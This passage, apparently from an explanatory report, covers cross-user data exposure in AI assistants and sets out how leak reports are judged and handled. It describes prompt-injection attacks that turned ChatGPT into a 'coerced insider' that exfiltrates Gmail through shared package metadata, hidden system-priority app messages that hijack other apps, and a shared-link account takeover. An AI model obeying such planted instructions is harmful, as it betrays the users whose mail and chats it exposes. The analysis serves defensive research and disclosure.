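The researchers also used the channel to send commands into the container and read the results. These commands bypassed the model and its safety checks, and nothing about them appeared in the chat. This gave the researchers control of the container ChatGPT had created for that conversation, but not of OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem itself. OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 30 March. A vendor can generally close this kind of path by letting containers look up only a short list of approved domain names, since a task such as drawing charts rarely requires any others.

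### Package metadata as a shared clipboard

Containers have no direct internet access, so OpenAI supplied packages, such as the charting package, through an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing and distributing software. Containers from different accounts could not communicate with each other, but they could all reach this service.

Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research reported on 8 September 2026 that ChatGPT's containers could also leave data for one another in Artifactory. Companies keep track of their software in Artifactory by attaching properties, which are small pieces of text or other data, to the items it stores. Any ChatGPT container could write a property and any other container could read it, including one from another account. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's description of the metadata as "a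 shared clipboard between containers that were supposed to be walled off". The researchers split data that was too large for one property into pieces and reassembled it in the receiving container.

On its own, the clipboard did not expose anyone's email. An attacker's container could read only what another container had written there, and there is no reason for a program that draws charts to copy a user's inbox into package metadata. Two people who wanted to exchange messages this way would have gained nothing over email. To steal data, the attacker had to get the victim's assistant to fetch it and write it to the clipboard, which required prompt injection.

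eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to plant the instruction. The victim could paste a malicious prompt, continue a shared conversation that already contained one, or use a custom GPT with the instruction hidden in its configuration. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker used a container in their own ChatGPT account to write a command into the package metadata.
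2. The victim sent an ordinary message in the chat that contained the planted instruction.
3. ChatGPT answered the message. In the same turn, it followed the planted instruction, read the attacker's command and carried it out.
4. ChatGPT wrote the result into the metadata, and the attacker's container collected it.

In the demonstration, the command was to retrieve email from the victim's connected Gmail account. Even without any connected apps, an attacker could obtain what the victim had told the assistant, and could use the same trick to reach a company's documents and code if the victim had connected Google Drive, Microsoft Teams or GitHub.

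Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider", because it has legitimate access and an outsider gets it to misuse that access. Both conditions in the formal statement of isolation failed here. Integrity failed because the attacker's input changed what the victim's assistant did, and confidentiality failed because the victim's email then changed what the attacker could read.

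Checks on outgoing web addresses, which OpenAI had used against earlier attacks, could not have stopped the transfer in Check Point's attack, because the data reached the attacker's ChatGPT session by moving between two parts of OpenAI's own system, without passing through an outside server. A network filter has a chance to block a transfer like the one in ShadowLeak, an attack the security company Radware demonstrated in September 2025. In that attack, a malicious email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a Gmail inbox to a server on the internet.

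Requiring the user's approval might have worked better. eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, under which the user must approve each action by a connected app. A user who asked for a packing list would have good reason to refuse a request to search Gmail. But if the user had asked for help with today's correspondence, they would probably approve the search, and the hidden task could then use the same permission.

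OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the Artifactory instance, and the channel had already stopped working when Check Point completed its report. Check Point warns that other assistants may have the same design weakness, which is plausible but is not a test result.

### What a container can leave behind

In early 2024, each ChatGPT user had a separate code container, but all the GPTs that a person used shared it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs* showed that any of these GPTs could read and overwrite files that the user had given to another GPT or to ChatGPT itself. For example, a photo-resizing GPT made by a stranger could have opened a tax return that the user had uploaded to another GPT. OpenAI addressed the problem in May 2024.

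In that case and in the Artifactory one, the container's walls held, but something outlived the task or lay outside the walls where others could reach it. For two containers A and B, a path from A to B exists if there is some item i such that

A can write i, and B can later read i.

The item can be a file, a property of a package, an entry in a log or the name of a temporary folder. A vendor that checks only whether A can connect to B will miss all of these. It would be more useful to list everything a container can change that will still exist after the container is gone. If a container only runs a user's code and returns files to the same user, other accounts should not be able to read anything on that list.

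Packages can remain shared, because every customer who wants a charting package wants an identical copy. The containers only need read access. If the vendor needs labels on packages, its own staff and software can write them. Even a read-only store may reveal a little through timing, since a package that another customer recently requested may arrive faster than one the store must first fetch. But learning that someone wanted a charting package is of little use to an attacker.

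*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) demonstrated a sandbox escape in Microsoft Copilot that began with a malicious document and let an attacker send prompts and read replies in the victim's chat session.

### Two features that were safe apart

In October 2026, researchers at the security firm Parameter found an attack on ChatGPT's website that did not require the victim's assistant to do anything, unlike the container attacks, which depended on getting a model to follow the attacker's instructions.

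ChatGPT's Preview feature can turn web code in a conversation into a small working page. A user might ask for a mortgage calculator and try it immediately. The page can contain any code, so ChatGPT runs it inside a restricted frame that comes from a separate web address. Browsers normally prevent code from one address from reading a page from another, so the calculator cannot read the ChatGPT page around it, where the user is signed in. The researchers tested this barrier and found that it worked.

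Frames from different addresses can still exchange messages because ordinary websites need them to. For example, an embedded map may have to send the page around it the name of the town the visitor clicked. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) compares the mechanism to a mail slot in a locked door. The exchange is safe as long as the receiving page checks who sent each message and treats its contents as untrusted.

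The other feature was an interactive graph. To draw one, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, an open-source library for mathematical notation, into the main page. Loading the library also installed a receiver for messages about its on-screen keyboard. The receiver accepted messages from any sender, and a message could include web code for the keyboard's layout.

The attack needed a graph and a Preview in the same conversation, because the graph supplied a receiver that would act on messages and the Preview could supply a hostile sender. Code in the Preview could send a "keyboard layout" to the main page, which inserted it as part of the page. The inserted material created a new frame, and the browser gave this frame the identity of chatgpt.com because chatgpt.com had created it.

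The remaining defence was a list, sent to the browser by ChatGPT's website, of the sources from which a page may load scripts. The list included YouTube, and the researchers found a way to make YouTube return code of their choosing. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) treats this as a way around the defence, not the cause of the problem, because an untrusted Preview could still have inserted material into the main page if YouTube had been removed from the list.

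It took the researchers several attempts to make the attack practical:

| Version | What the victim had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A ChatGPT app run by the researchers sent the messages | Connect or use the app | Worked, but needed the victim's help |
| An attached file sent the messages | Open a shared conversation | Failed, because the shared copy left out the graph and so had no receiver |
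| One shared conversation contained both a graph and a Preview | Open the link and click Preview once | Worked most reliably |
| The same, with the Preview set to open by itself | Open the link | Worked in three tests on a separate account |

The attacker's code ran in the session of any signed-in user who opened the link. It could list that person's conversations, open one the person had never shared, and send text from it to an outside server. Goyal writes that the code could call ChatGPT's internal functions directly, as the user, which amounted to taking over the account.

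The ownership check that would have prevented the Meta AI flaw does not stop this attack, because the request comes from the victim's own browser and session. A separate database for each customer would not have stopped it either, because it would still have answered the request. Project-only memory does not help, since it limits what the model may use in a reply and not what the account holder may open.

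InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, passes on the advice to open links from unknown sources in a private browser window without logging in. This would have protected users from the attack, because the attacker's code would still have run but without access to an account.

On 18 October 2026, Parameter reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. OpenAI confirmed it on 21 October, according to InternetUA. OpenAI reproduced both the code execution and the access to a private chat, and raised the flaw's rating from P2 to P1, the most serious category. By 26 October, both versions of the website then in use rejected the messages the attack relied on. Parameter published its account on 28 October.

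OpenAI paid $5,000 for the report of Parameter's attack, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw. Meta paid Sandeep twice as much for a flaw that exposed other people's prompts and generated images, although Parameter's attack could reach whole conversations and act on the account.

The researchers ran their tests between test accounts and took only a small portion of one private chat. They do not report that anyone used the flaw against real people. InternetUA writes that the script stole all of a user's private messages, which an attacker might have done but the researchers did not.

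OpenAI was right to fix the flaw at the receiver. The researchers traced the flaw to three design choices: MathLive didn't check the sender, it accepted web code as a keyboard layout, and the page let that code create an unrestricted frame with ChatGPT's identity. Changing any one of them would have stopped this attack, but fixing all three is still worthwhile because the next library someone adds to the page may include its own receiver.

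Testing each feature separately would probably not have revealed the problem. If 40 features can appear in a conversation, there are 780 pairs to test, and some faults appear only when three features are combined. A team can instead keep a list of every message receiver on the main page and test each one with a message from an untrusted frame. The number of tests then grows with the number of receivers rather than the number of feature combinations.

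In November 2026 Check Point disclosed a different flaw in Preview that let malicious content get around Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to limit data theft through prompt injection. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September (The Hacker News, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026).

### Shared chats in search results

The Parameter flaw endangered people who opened a shared link. A shared link can also expose the person who created it, even without a flaw, because it is meant to let others read the conversation.

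The address of a shared chat typically contains a random string too long to guess, but anyone who has the address can read the chat and pass the address on. If someone posts it on a public forum, a search engine may index the page. Strangers can then find the chat by searching for a name or phrase in it.

In the summer of 2025, people found thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations through Google. OpenAI had offered a checkbox that let search engines find a shared chat. The users had ticked it, but many of the chats were so personal that they probably hadn't understood that strangers could find them. OpenAI removed the option within days and said it had made accidental sharing too easy.

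In July 2026 shared Claude conversations also turned up in search engines. The pages existed because users had created links to them, and Claude's servers showed each page to visitors who had the right address. No unshared chats became public this way. This episode, like the ChatGPT one, therefore differs from a cross-user leak such as the one Redis caused in March 2023.

Whether such an episode breaks a vendor's promise depends on what the user saw before sharing. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, creating a link adds a permitted flow from the chat to anyone who has the address. A search engine has the address, so on a literal reading it breaks no rule. But someone who sends a link to their sister expects only her, or perhaps the family, to read the chat. If the button is labelled only "share", the vendor can't reasonably treat a click as consent to appear in search results. If the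 button carries a notice that anyone on the internet may find the conversation, the vendor has a better defence, although the ChatGPT episode suggests that many people don't read such notices.

Vendors can reduce the risk of shared chats appearing in search results, but the two usual tools interfere with each other. A robots.txt file asks search engines not to fetch certain pages, though a search engine that respects it may still list an address it found on another site. A noindex tag in a page tells search engines not to list that page, but they must fetch the page to read the tag, so a vendor that blocks fetching may prevent its own tag from working. For shared chats, the tag is usually the better choice. Links that expire after a month would help more, because many people forget they created them.

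ChatGPT users can find their shared links under data controls in the settings and delete them one at a time or all at once. A deleted link stops working, but copies that other people or archives have made remain.

These incidents are often reported as "private chats leaked". The quickest way to sort them is by whether the exposed conversations had share links. In the 302.ai case, the exposure did not depend on share links, because anyone could read the storage. With Parameter's flaw, the attacker had shared a conversation but the victim had not. In the search-engine episodes, the people whose chats became public had shared them, and the dispute is over whether they knew who would be able to see them.

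### Apps that write into the same conversation

A connected app is an outside service that the user has chosen to add. ChatGPT's app directory opened in December 2025 with apps for booking flights, keeping calendars, learning languages and other tasks. Once a user connects an app, it is available in every chat, and ChatGPT may use it when it seems relevant, even if the user has not mentioned it.

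Wang and colleagues examined how well ChatGPT keeps these apps apart. On 4 May 2026 they collected the records of all 888 apps in the public directory, along with the code for each app's on-screen interface if it had one. They requested only what any user would receive on connecting the app. According to the records, 369 of the apps were published in March. The researchers then used a program to search the interface code for calls to the functions ChatGPT offers to app developers. The program could process the code from 806 apps. They also ran these functions to see how they behaved.

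App interfaces are fairly well separated from ChatGPT. Each one runs in frames from a separate web address, as a Preview does, so the browser prevents it from reading the main page. But every app's output ends up in the shared context, which has no such barrier.

Apps can also send the model a follow-up message without waiting for the model to call them. Many apps use this function sensibly. For example, a language app requests a practice sentence after a vocabulary quiz, and a recipe app requests ingredient substitutions. But the function also accepted two options that OpenAI's documentation did not mention. One raised the message from the lowest priority to system priority, the highest, and the other hid the message from the user. An app could use both at once. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI created the options for its own apps and accidentally made them available to all others.

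Wang and colleagues then built attacks in which a malicious app misused a harmless one. In one form, the malicious app planted a condition that took effect later, so that when the user asked for a hotel in Tokyo, ChatGPT told a harmless booking app to search in Osaka. In the other, the planted message made ChatGPT use the harmless app immediately, with details the attacker had chosen and without any request from the user. They tested both forms on six ChatGPT models, from o3 to GPT 5.5 Thinking.

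Computer scientists call this a confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program with authority to act for someone, and an outsider who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it for them. The booking app could not detect the fraud because the request came from ChatGPT in the normal form. The user would see a wrong result from the booking app and would probably blame the app or the model, which is known to make mistakes.

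The demonstrations show a failure of integrity, but no user's data reached another user. The same channel might also allow data theft and planted memories, which Wang and colleagues left to future work. The attack requires the victim to have already connected the malicious app, and OpenAI reviews apps before listing them. The researchers manually checked a sample of apps that send follow-up messages and found their uses legitimate. Their results show what an app could do, but not that any of the 888 apps was doing it.

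The review offers limited protection. Some apps compose their follow-up messages while they run, often from text supplied by the developer's server, so a reviewer who reads the interface code may not know what the app will send later. Reviewers also examine apps one at a time, but these attacks need two. If each app can influence every other, 888 apps form 888 × 887 = 787,656 ordered pairs, too many to test.

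Wang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, but the undocumented options still worked when they wrote the paper. As a first step, they propose that ChatGPT reject those options and label each follow-up message with the name of the app that sent it. These changes would take little work and would fix the worst part of the problem: users could see the messages, and the model would no longer receive them as if they came from OpenAI. An app could still place a persuasive sentence in its ordinary output. Removing the follow-up function altogether would not prevent that either, and it would break many legitimate apps.

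For a lasting fix, they want ChatGPT to divide the context into parts, track where each piece of text came from, or give each app specific permissions that the software enforces. With such permissions, when the user planning the Tokyo trip asks for a hotel, the software could record the city from the user's own message and refuse to search for any other city until the user confirms it. The flight app could pass the calendar a date and a flight number in fixed fields, with no free text that could hide an instruction. This works for bookings and appointments but rather badly for a request such as "plan my weekend from whatever my apps know", because the model has to read everything to answer it.

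Until OpenAI makes such a change, users can lower their risk by disconnecting apps they no longer need. Going from ten connected apps to three cuts the number of ordered pairs in which one app could misuse another from 90 to six.

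## Telling a real leak from invented text

In most of the tests described so far, researchers controlled both accounts, so they knew whose text had leaked. But a user who asks for a soup recipe and gets blood test results doesn't know whether they came from another customer or the model invented them.

A model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. It has learned from huge numbers of medical letters, error messages and file listings, so it can invent a patient whose date of birth fits her age and whose test results fit her diagnosis. Readers tend to take such consistency as a sign that a record is real.

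### Four explanations for the same reply

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What could mislead an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-user leak | The text matches another customer's data, or the server generated the reply for another customer's request | Common text, such as a standard contract clause, matches many customers' data |
| Model error | The server's records show that the model wrote the text from a context holding only this user's material | The model may have learned a real person's name in training |
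| Compromised account | Chats the user never wrote appear in the history, and the account has logins from unfamiliar places | A faulty history lookup could also show strangers' chats |
| Fault in the customer's own software | The vendor sent the right reply, but the customer's program showed a different one | The end user sees only the program and may blame the vendor |

A case from January 2024 shows how easily people can confuse two of these. The Decoder's *ChatGPT user finds other people's private conversations and passwords in his history* reports that a man returned to ChatGPT and found conversations he had not written. They included usernames and passwords from a support system for a prescription drug portal, details of an unpublished research proposal and a PHP script. A model's reply doesn't normally add old chats to a user's history, so the model probably hadn't invented them. The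 case looked like a repeat of the March 2023 fault, but OpenAI later attributed it to account takeover. By that explanation, someone else had used his login, and the service had correctly saved their chats to his history.

Technical faults can also disturb a model's output without exposing anyone's data. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025. One occasionally made the model choose very unlikely tokens, so someone writing in English might see a Thai word in the middle of an answer. Another sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic reported that the misrouting made answers worse, not that it sent users answers to other people's questions, though the term "misrouted requests" could suggest a leak.

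A bug that loses the user's conversation could look like a leak of someone else's. Given an empty conversation, a chat model may write a plausible question and then answer it. The user would see a coherent exchange on an unrelated subject, though none of it came from another customer.

Software can also mislabel text that the model wrote earlier in the same conversation. *Claude mixes up* describes cases in which Claude's own messages were labelled as the user's, and Claude then insisted the user had said them. The article attributes the error to the software around the model. An instruction the user never gave may therefore be the assistant's own words.

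### A report that OpenAI rejected and later rewarded

*Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a reply containing what looked like another person's health records, along with material that resembled an uploaded file. Adam Uzonyi is an independent security researcher, but he writes that he was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes and had not tried to provoke a leak.

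He reported it through Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bug bounty. At first he suspected a missing ownership check, the kind of flaw Sandeep found in Meta AI. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible", said it had too little information to repeat the finding, and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed another report, insisting the data was real, and reviewers marked it as a duplicate. He then sent one whose title began with "URGENT" and mentioned prompt injection, though he later concluded that no injection had been involved.

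The closed report was then reopened. A wider internal review had confirmed the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions", according to the message Uzonyi received. OpenAI rated the report P1, paid $2,000 and marked it resolved. Uzonyi points out that his evidence was the same at the rejection and the award, and that only the depth of the review had changed.

The published account contradicts itself on the most important point, whether OpenAI confirmed that the text was another user's data. In the abstract, Uzonyi describes the text as "later confirmed by the vendor to be authentic session and file data" belonging to an unrelated user. Further down the same page, he writes that OpenAI did not confirm this, nor did it confirm that the text contained personal or health information. He also writes in one place that OpenAI's validation depended on comparing his report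 with internal logs, but in another he calls that comparison an unconfirmed inference.

The denial deserves more weight than the abstract because it is specific, weakens Uzonyi's own case, and fits the rest of what he reports from OpenAI. The company acknowledged only "unexpected model output" that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information. The page still carries a notice that OpenAI had not approved the paper for publication, although Bugcrowd lists the report as disclosed. Uzonyi may therefore have added the denial to an older draft without correcting the abstract.

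OpenAI confirmed and fixed a technical fault, but did not confirm that Uzonyi had received another user's records. The P1 rating makes a real exposure more plausible, since a company has little reason to give its highest rating to harmless invented text. But it might give that rating to a fault that could have exposed data, even if this particular patient never existed.

Uzonyi suggests two possible causes but tested neither. One is a cache mix-up, in which the server attaches one user's stored state to another user's request. This is conceivable because a llama.cpp server restored other clients' conversations in an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, though a client had to request the saved state. The timing attacks that Uzonyi cites offer less support, as he acknowledges, because they reveal text through the speed of replies, not in the replies themselves.

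The other suggested cause is a document search without a tenant filter. This would explain why the text resembled a file, but a model can imitate a file's layout as easily as it can invent a name. OpenAI could probably distinguish a faulty search from a cache mix-up by checking the context. A faulty search would leave a passage there with another owner's identifier, whereas after a cache mix-up the text of the context might look normal.

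### The Claude reports of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, Claude API users said they had received replies to other people's requests. *AI API security* (2026), a post by the browser security vendor cside, reports that in one widely shared case, one person's task appeared in a reply to an unrelated user. Several recipients said they had checked their own programs before blaming Anthropic.

Anthropic's status page for that afternoon recorded "elevated errors on many Claude models". The copy of that notice in IsDown's *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026) contains nothing about misdelivered replies. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026) lists the Claude website, the API, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding assistant) and Claude Cowork among the affected products. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026),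 the errors began at 15:08 UTC and Anthropic declared all models recovered by 18:27.

The lack of any mention of misdelivered replies on Anthropic's status page is weak evidence about whether they occurred. Companies use status pages to report whether a service is working, and early entries can be wrong even about that. At 15:43 Anthropic wrote that only Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still had problems, but in its final report it gave recovery times of 16:23 for Sonnet 4.6 and 17:29 for Opus 4.5. Anthropic appears to have published no later explanation of the users' reports.

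In its summary, cside writes that the incident matches the March 2023 fault at OpenAI, but in the body of the post it more cautiously calls a leak an early interpretation that Anthropic had not confirmed. The comparison has some merit, because an overloaded service produces many cancelled requests, which caused the mix-ups in 2023. But customers' own programs also cancel and retry slow requests during an outage, and a program that mishandles reused connections could show one of its users another user's answer. An overloaded model service might also return malformed text. All of these explanations become more likely during the same three hours.

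The number of reports doesn't show whether a leak is real, because people who have just read about one are more likely to interpret an odd answer as a leak. It would be much stronger evidence if the person who wrote the misplaced task recognised it, but cside doesn't mention anyone who did. cside declined to reproduce the screenshots because they contained another customer's prompt. That was considerate, but it assumes the text came from another customer, which is what the screenshots were supposed to prove.

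WeaselsWin's *Claude Code AI Assistant Reportedly Shows Other Users' Responses in Sessions* collects similar complaints but gives no date linking them to 5 June. At the start of July, Cosmic (2026) reported that a user had filed a public bug report about possible leakage between a company's Claude workspace and consumer accounts, and that Anthropic had not yet clarified it.

Engineers who discussed the July report disagreed about why unexpected text about the game Minecraft had appeared. Some noticed that the user's own files included minecraft.py, part of a common programming package, which might have led the model off the subject. Others suspected the cache, because the text had appeared in the first reply after a pause of more than five minutes. One engineer objected that a cache leak should appear when the server reuses stored work, and that after such a pause the server would have recomputed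 everything from the user's own text.

That is a good argument against a wrongly matched cache entry. It does not rule out a server that stored the new results in memory without clearing out someone else's, or one that split up a batch of replies incorrectly. The user had wondered whether a colleague was discussing Minecraft in another session, and one critic pointed out that he could have asked the colleague.

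Other reports are even weaker evidence. In *I just got someone else's chat title in Claude Code*, from October 2025, a programmer found his conversation about a MySQL database unchanged but under a title about Python and web scraping. The title could have belonged to a stranger, but it was also generic enough for a model to invent. The programmer had also just moved the project folder and moved it back, which might have caused an error in the software on his computer. Reports in May 2026 about ChatGPT's desktop app and in June about the Claude.ai website are also unconfirmed.

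### How much specific detail should count

Cursor, an AI code editor that uses models from several companies, has repeatedly faced the same complaint. In *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, canardleteer reports that he was writing a Rust program on a Linux computer in July 2026 when the assistant, without any new message from him, stopped working on it and began looking for files from a Chinese web project on somebody's Mac.

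A Cursor employee answered that the model had made it all up. The user, canardleteer, asked how the company could know that before seeing the conversation. He had questioned the model in the same session, and he quoted its answer that invented text would have been vaguer, while this text had a particular username and a coherent set of file names. The model had no access to Cursor's server logs. The employee replied that models can generate highly specific names and project histories.

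Their disagreement comes down to how often invented text contains such detail. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this:

odds of a leak after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if leak) / P(evidence if no leak)

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a vendor receives 1,000 reports of a stranger's text, of which 10 are real leaks. Nine of the 10 contain specific, consistent detail. If 30% of the other 990 do as well, that makes 297 false reports with detail, and the probability that a detailed report describes a real leak is

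9 / (9 + 297) ≈ 2.9%

The detail triples the odds of a leak, but a leak is still unlikely because real leaks are rare. If only 1% of false reports contained such detail, there would be about 10 detailed false reports instead of 297, and the probability of a leak would be about 48%. People who see models invent convincing detail every day will therefore find Cursor's answer obvious, while those who believe this is rare will find it evasive.

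The vendor can then try to repeat the problem or check the server's records:

| Further evidence about a detailed report | Probability if it is a leak | Probability if it is not | Resulting probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty attempts to repeat it fail | 98% | 98% | 2.9% |
| The text matches another customer's records | 95% | 0.1% | 97% |
| The text matches no other customer's records | 5% | 99.9% | 0.15% |

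The figures for repetition are based on an assumed one-in-a-thousand chance that the odd reply would recur on each attempt, whether the cause was a timing fault or a rare invention by the model. Twenty failed attempts are therefore equally likely in both cases and don't help tell them apart. Even a successful repetition would be ambiguous, because a model can invent the same person twice or repeat the same passage from its training data. The records can settle the question because they contain the other customer's text, which the prompt cannot supply.

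Finding the text in another customer's files is convincing evidence of a leak only if the text is distinctive. In *Foreign code in agent response*, a user working with one web framework received a tutorial for another, built around a sample finance app. Many customers probably have similar code, so a match with one customer's files would prove little.

Uzonyi concludes from his own case that someone who can check the records should review any report containing specific personal data before it is closed. In the invented example, most such reports are false, and the vendor would have to check 306 detailed reports to find nine leaks, or 34 per leak. That still seems a reasonable amount of work to find out that a service is disclosing medical records.

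### Which records settle it

In *Cross-session content leakage*, another Cursor user asked about a serial port and received file paths and command output that seemed to come from somebody else's computer. He supplied the request identifier, a code that the service assigns to each request so that staff can find it in the logs. An employee traced the request and said that it had run on one server under one user, with no other sessions mixed in.

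The foreign file paths could have been real even though every attempt to open them failed. The assistant was running commands on the user's own machine, where a stranger's files would be missing too. The employee was therefore wrong to cite the failures as further proof that the paths were invented. The failed commands did show that the assistant had acted on text its user never wrote, which Cursor logged as a separate problem.

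The server trace is better evidence, though it depends on what the employee compared. For the unexpected tutorial, Cursor found that the whole chat belonged to the user's account. The requests in the Vertex AI fault would also have belonged to the right accounts, since the proxies mixed up the replies afterwards. A thorough check would compare three things:

1. The reply the user received with the reply the model generated for that request. A difference points to a fault in delivery.
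2. Every piece of text in the model's context with its owner. Another customer's text points to a fault in the history lookup, the document search or a similar step.
3. Every cache entry the server loaded with the text and the account it was meant for. A wrong entry could affect the reply even if the written context looks clean.

If all three are in order, the model almost certainly produced the text itself, and the vendor can say so with some confidence, but the user still has to trust the vendor. The Cursor employee admitted that invented and leaked text look the same to the user, and canardleteer had even less information. He sent in his transcript and the identifiers, and an employee opened a ticket, but he later wrote that he had received no ticket number or findings.

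His transcript contained no web search, and the strange file names first appeared in the model's own requests, before any tool had returned them. His computer had therefore not supplied the text by accident. But the transcript could not show whether the model had invented the names or found them in a context that Cursor or the model's provider had assembled wrongly.

Developers who build on a vendor's API can prepare for such disputes by logging the time, model name, status code and request identifier of each call, as VPNCentral recommends. If they also record which of their users made each request, they can tell whether their own program showed a correct reply to the wrong person.

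A developer can also put a random code in each request and tell the model to repeat it at the start of the reply. A swapped reply would have a different code, or no code if it was meant for another company's user. An invented answer would usually have the right code. A missing code alone is weak evidence of a swap, because models sometimes ignore instructions.

Vendors can also plant random markers like those of Ibrahim and colleagues in test accounts on the live service and have software search for them in replies to other users. However, if one account in 100,000 is a test account and leaks affect accounts at random, about 100,000 conversations will leak, on average, before one contains a marker. Test accounts can therefore reveal a widespread fault quickly, but finding no markers can't refute a single user's report.

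### Checking without reading everyone's chats

Privacy rules that limit a vendor's staff from seeing conversations also make these checks harder. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic wrote that its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

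Cursor asked canardleteer to turn off Cursor's privacy mode, if possible, before trying to re-create the problem. That might help with a persistent fault, but it can't recover a reply from a session that has ended, and a fault that depends on timing may not happen again. Customers whose contracts forbid the vendor from keeping any text have the same problem, because there may be no stored text to compare.

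Software can do part of the comparison without showing anyone a conversation. The model server could compute a fingerprint of each reply, a short code that changes if any character changes, and store it with the request identifier. When a user reports an odd reply, the software computes the fingerprint of the submitted text and looks for a match among the stored ones. If the match belongs to the user's own request, the service delivered what the model wrote, but if it belongs to another customer's request, the service has swapped two replies. The vendor should compute the fingerprints with a secret key so that someone who steals the list can't use it to test guesses about the text.

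A fingerprint of the whole reply would not reveal that another customer's document had entered the context, because the model would still have generated that reply for that user. To detect this, the vendor would need fingerprints of shorter passages in stored files and chats, which take more space and produce more accidental matches. If the model had paraphrased the document, those fingerprints would not match either, and an authorised employee would have to read the reply and the document.

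## How vendors receive and judge reports

Only the vendor has the records that can confirm or refute a report of leaked text, so the report has to reach someone there who can search them. Most vendors, however, designed their reporting channels for researchers who have found a flaw, can reproduce it and hope to publish it. These channels follow coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the vendor fixes it or an agreed period ends.

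### From the first report to the fix

Suppose a researcher finds that an assistant will send a stored file to an account that doesn't own it. She confirms this using two accounts of her own, records the steps and the request identifiers, and submits them through a bounty platform, a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that runs bug bounties for vendors. The report then goes through triage, a first review to decide whether it is valid, in scope and urgent. The reviewer may work for the platform and have no access to the vendor's logs. If the report passes, the vendor's engineers reproduce the fault, find its cause and fix it, and the vendor and researcher agree on a publication date. Parameter's attack on ChatGPT went through this whole process in ten days.

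Few reports earn a reward. In 2024 Meta received nearly 10,000 and paid for nearly 600, or about 6%, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). The main reasons Meta gives for closing a report include that it describes an ordinary bug, a missing feature or something outside the programme. A reviewer who expects the next report to be ineligible will usually be right. But that expectation may lead them to close a valid report when the only evidence is a single odd reply, as with the ChatGPT report that a reviewer closed and OpenAI later rewarded.

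If a vendor doesn't answer, or a flaw affects several companies, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, who finds the right contact at each company, passes on the report and helps everyone agree on one publication date. Many countries have a national coordinator, and in the US the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work for decades. It normally publishes 45 days after the first report, even if no fix exists, which gives slow vendors a reason to act sooner.

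Two international standards describe the vendor's side of the process. ISO/IEC 29147, last revised in 2018, covers dealings with outsiders. A vendor that follows it publishes a policy and a means of contact, acknowledges reports, keeps the reporter informed and issues an advisory that explains the remedy. ISO/IEC 30111, revised in 2019, covers the vendor's internal work of confirming the flaw, finding its cause, checking whether other products share it, testing and releasing a fix, and watching for problems afterwards. Neither standard sets a deadline for repairs, and both predate today's chat assistants.

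### What the vendors' terms offer

Vendors often revise their terms, so those in the table may be out of date. The table uses OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules as they stood in July 2024, with the higher maximum reward from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The figures for Google's AI programme come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, and those for Microsoft come from its *Copilot Bounty Program* page. xAI's terms come from a contact file that expired on 7 June 2026, so they may have changed since.

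| Vendor and date of terms | Where to report | What the programme covers | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024 | Bugcrowd | Security flaws in listed systems | From $200 to $20,000; maximum raised to $100,000 in March 2025 |
| Anthropic, 7 May 2026 | HackerOne | Anthropic's infrastructure and code | No general scale in the policy |
| Google, October 2025 | Google's own AI programme | AI products, in three tiers | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
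| Microsoft, 20 October 2026 | Microsoft's researcher portal | Copilot used with a personal account | $100 to $30,000 |
| Meta, undated | A form on Meta's website | Meta AI's website and many other products | At least $500 if Meta pays |
| xAI, expired 7 June 2026 | HackerOne or email | Product flaws that affect xAI's users or employees | $250 to $20,000 |

Microsoft's Copilot bounty programme does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version. Microsoft ran a separate bounty for it from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. Reports outside the Copilot programme may still earn an award under Microsoft's standard award policy.

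Several programmes favour faults that happen every time. Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail its staff need to reproduce the problem, and it may close theoretical reports written by AI. Microsoft and xAI also require a flaw to be reproducible. These conditions suit a researcher who tests with two accounts, but they exclude most people who have received a stranger's text once and can't make it happen again. Microsoft also asks for the conversation's identifier, which would lead its staff to the right records. For a suspected cross-user leak, a vendor could accept that identifier in place of a reproduction.

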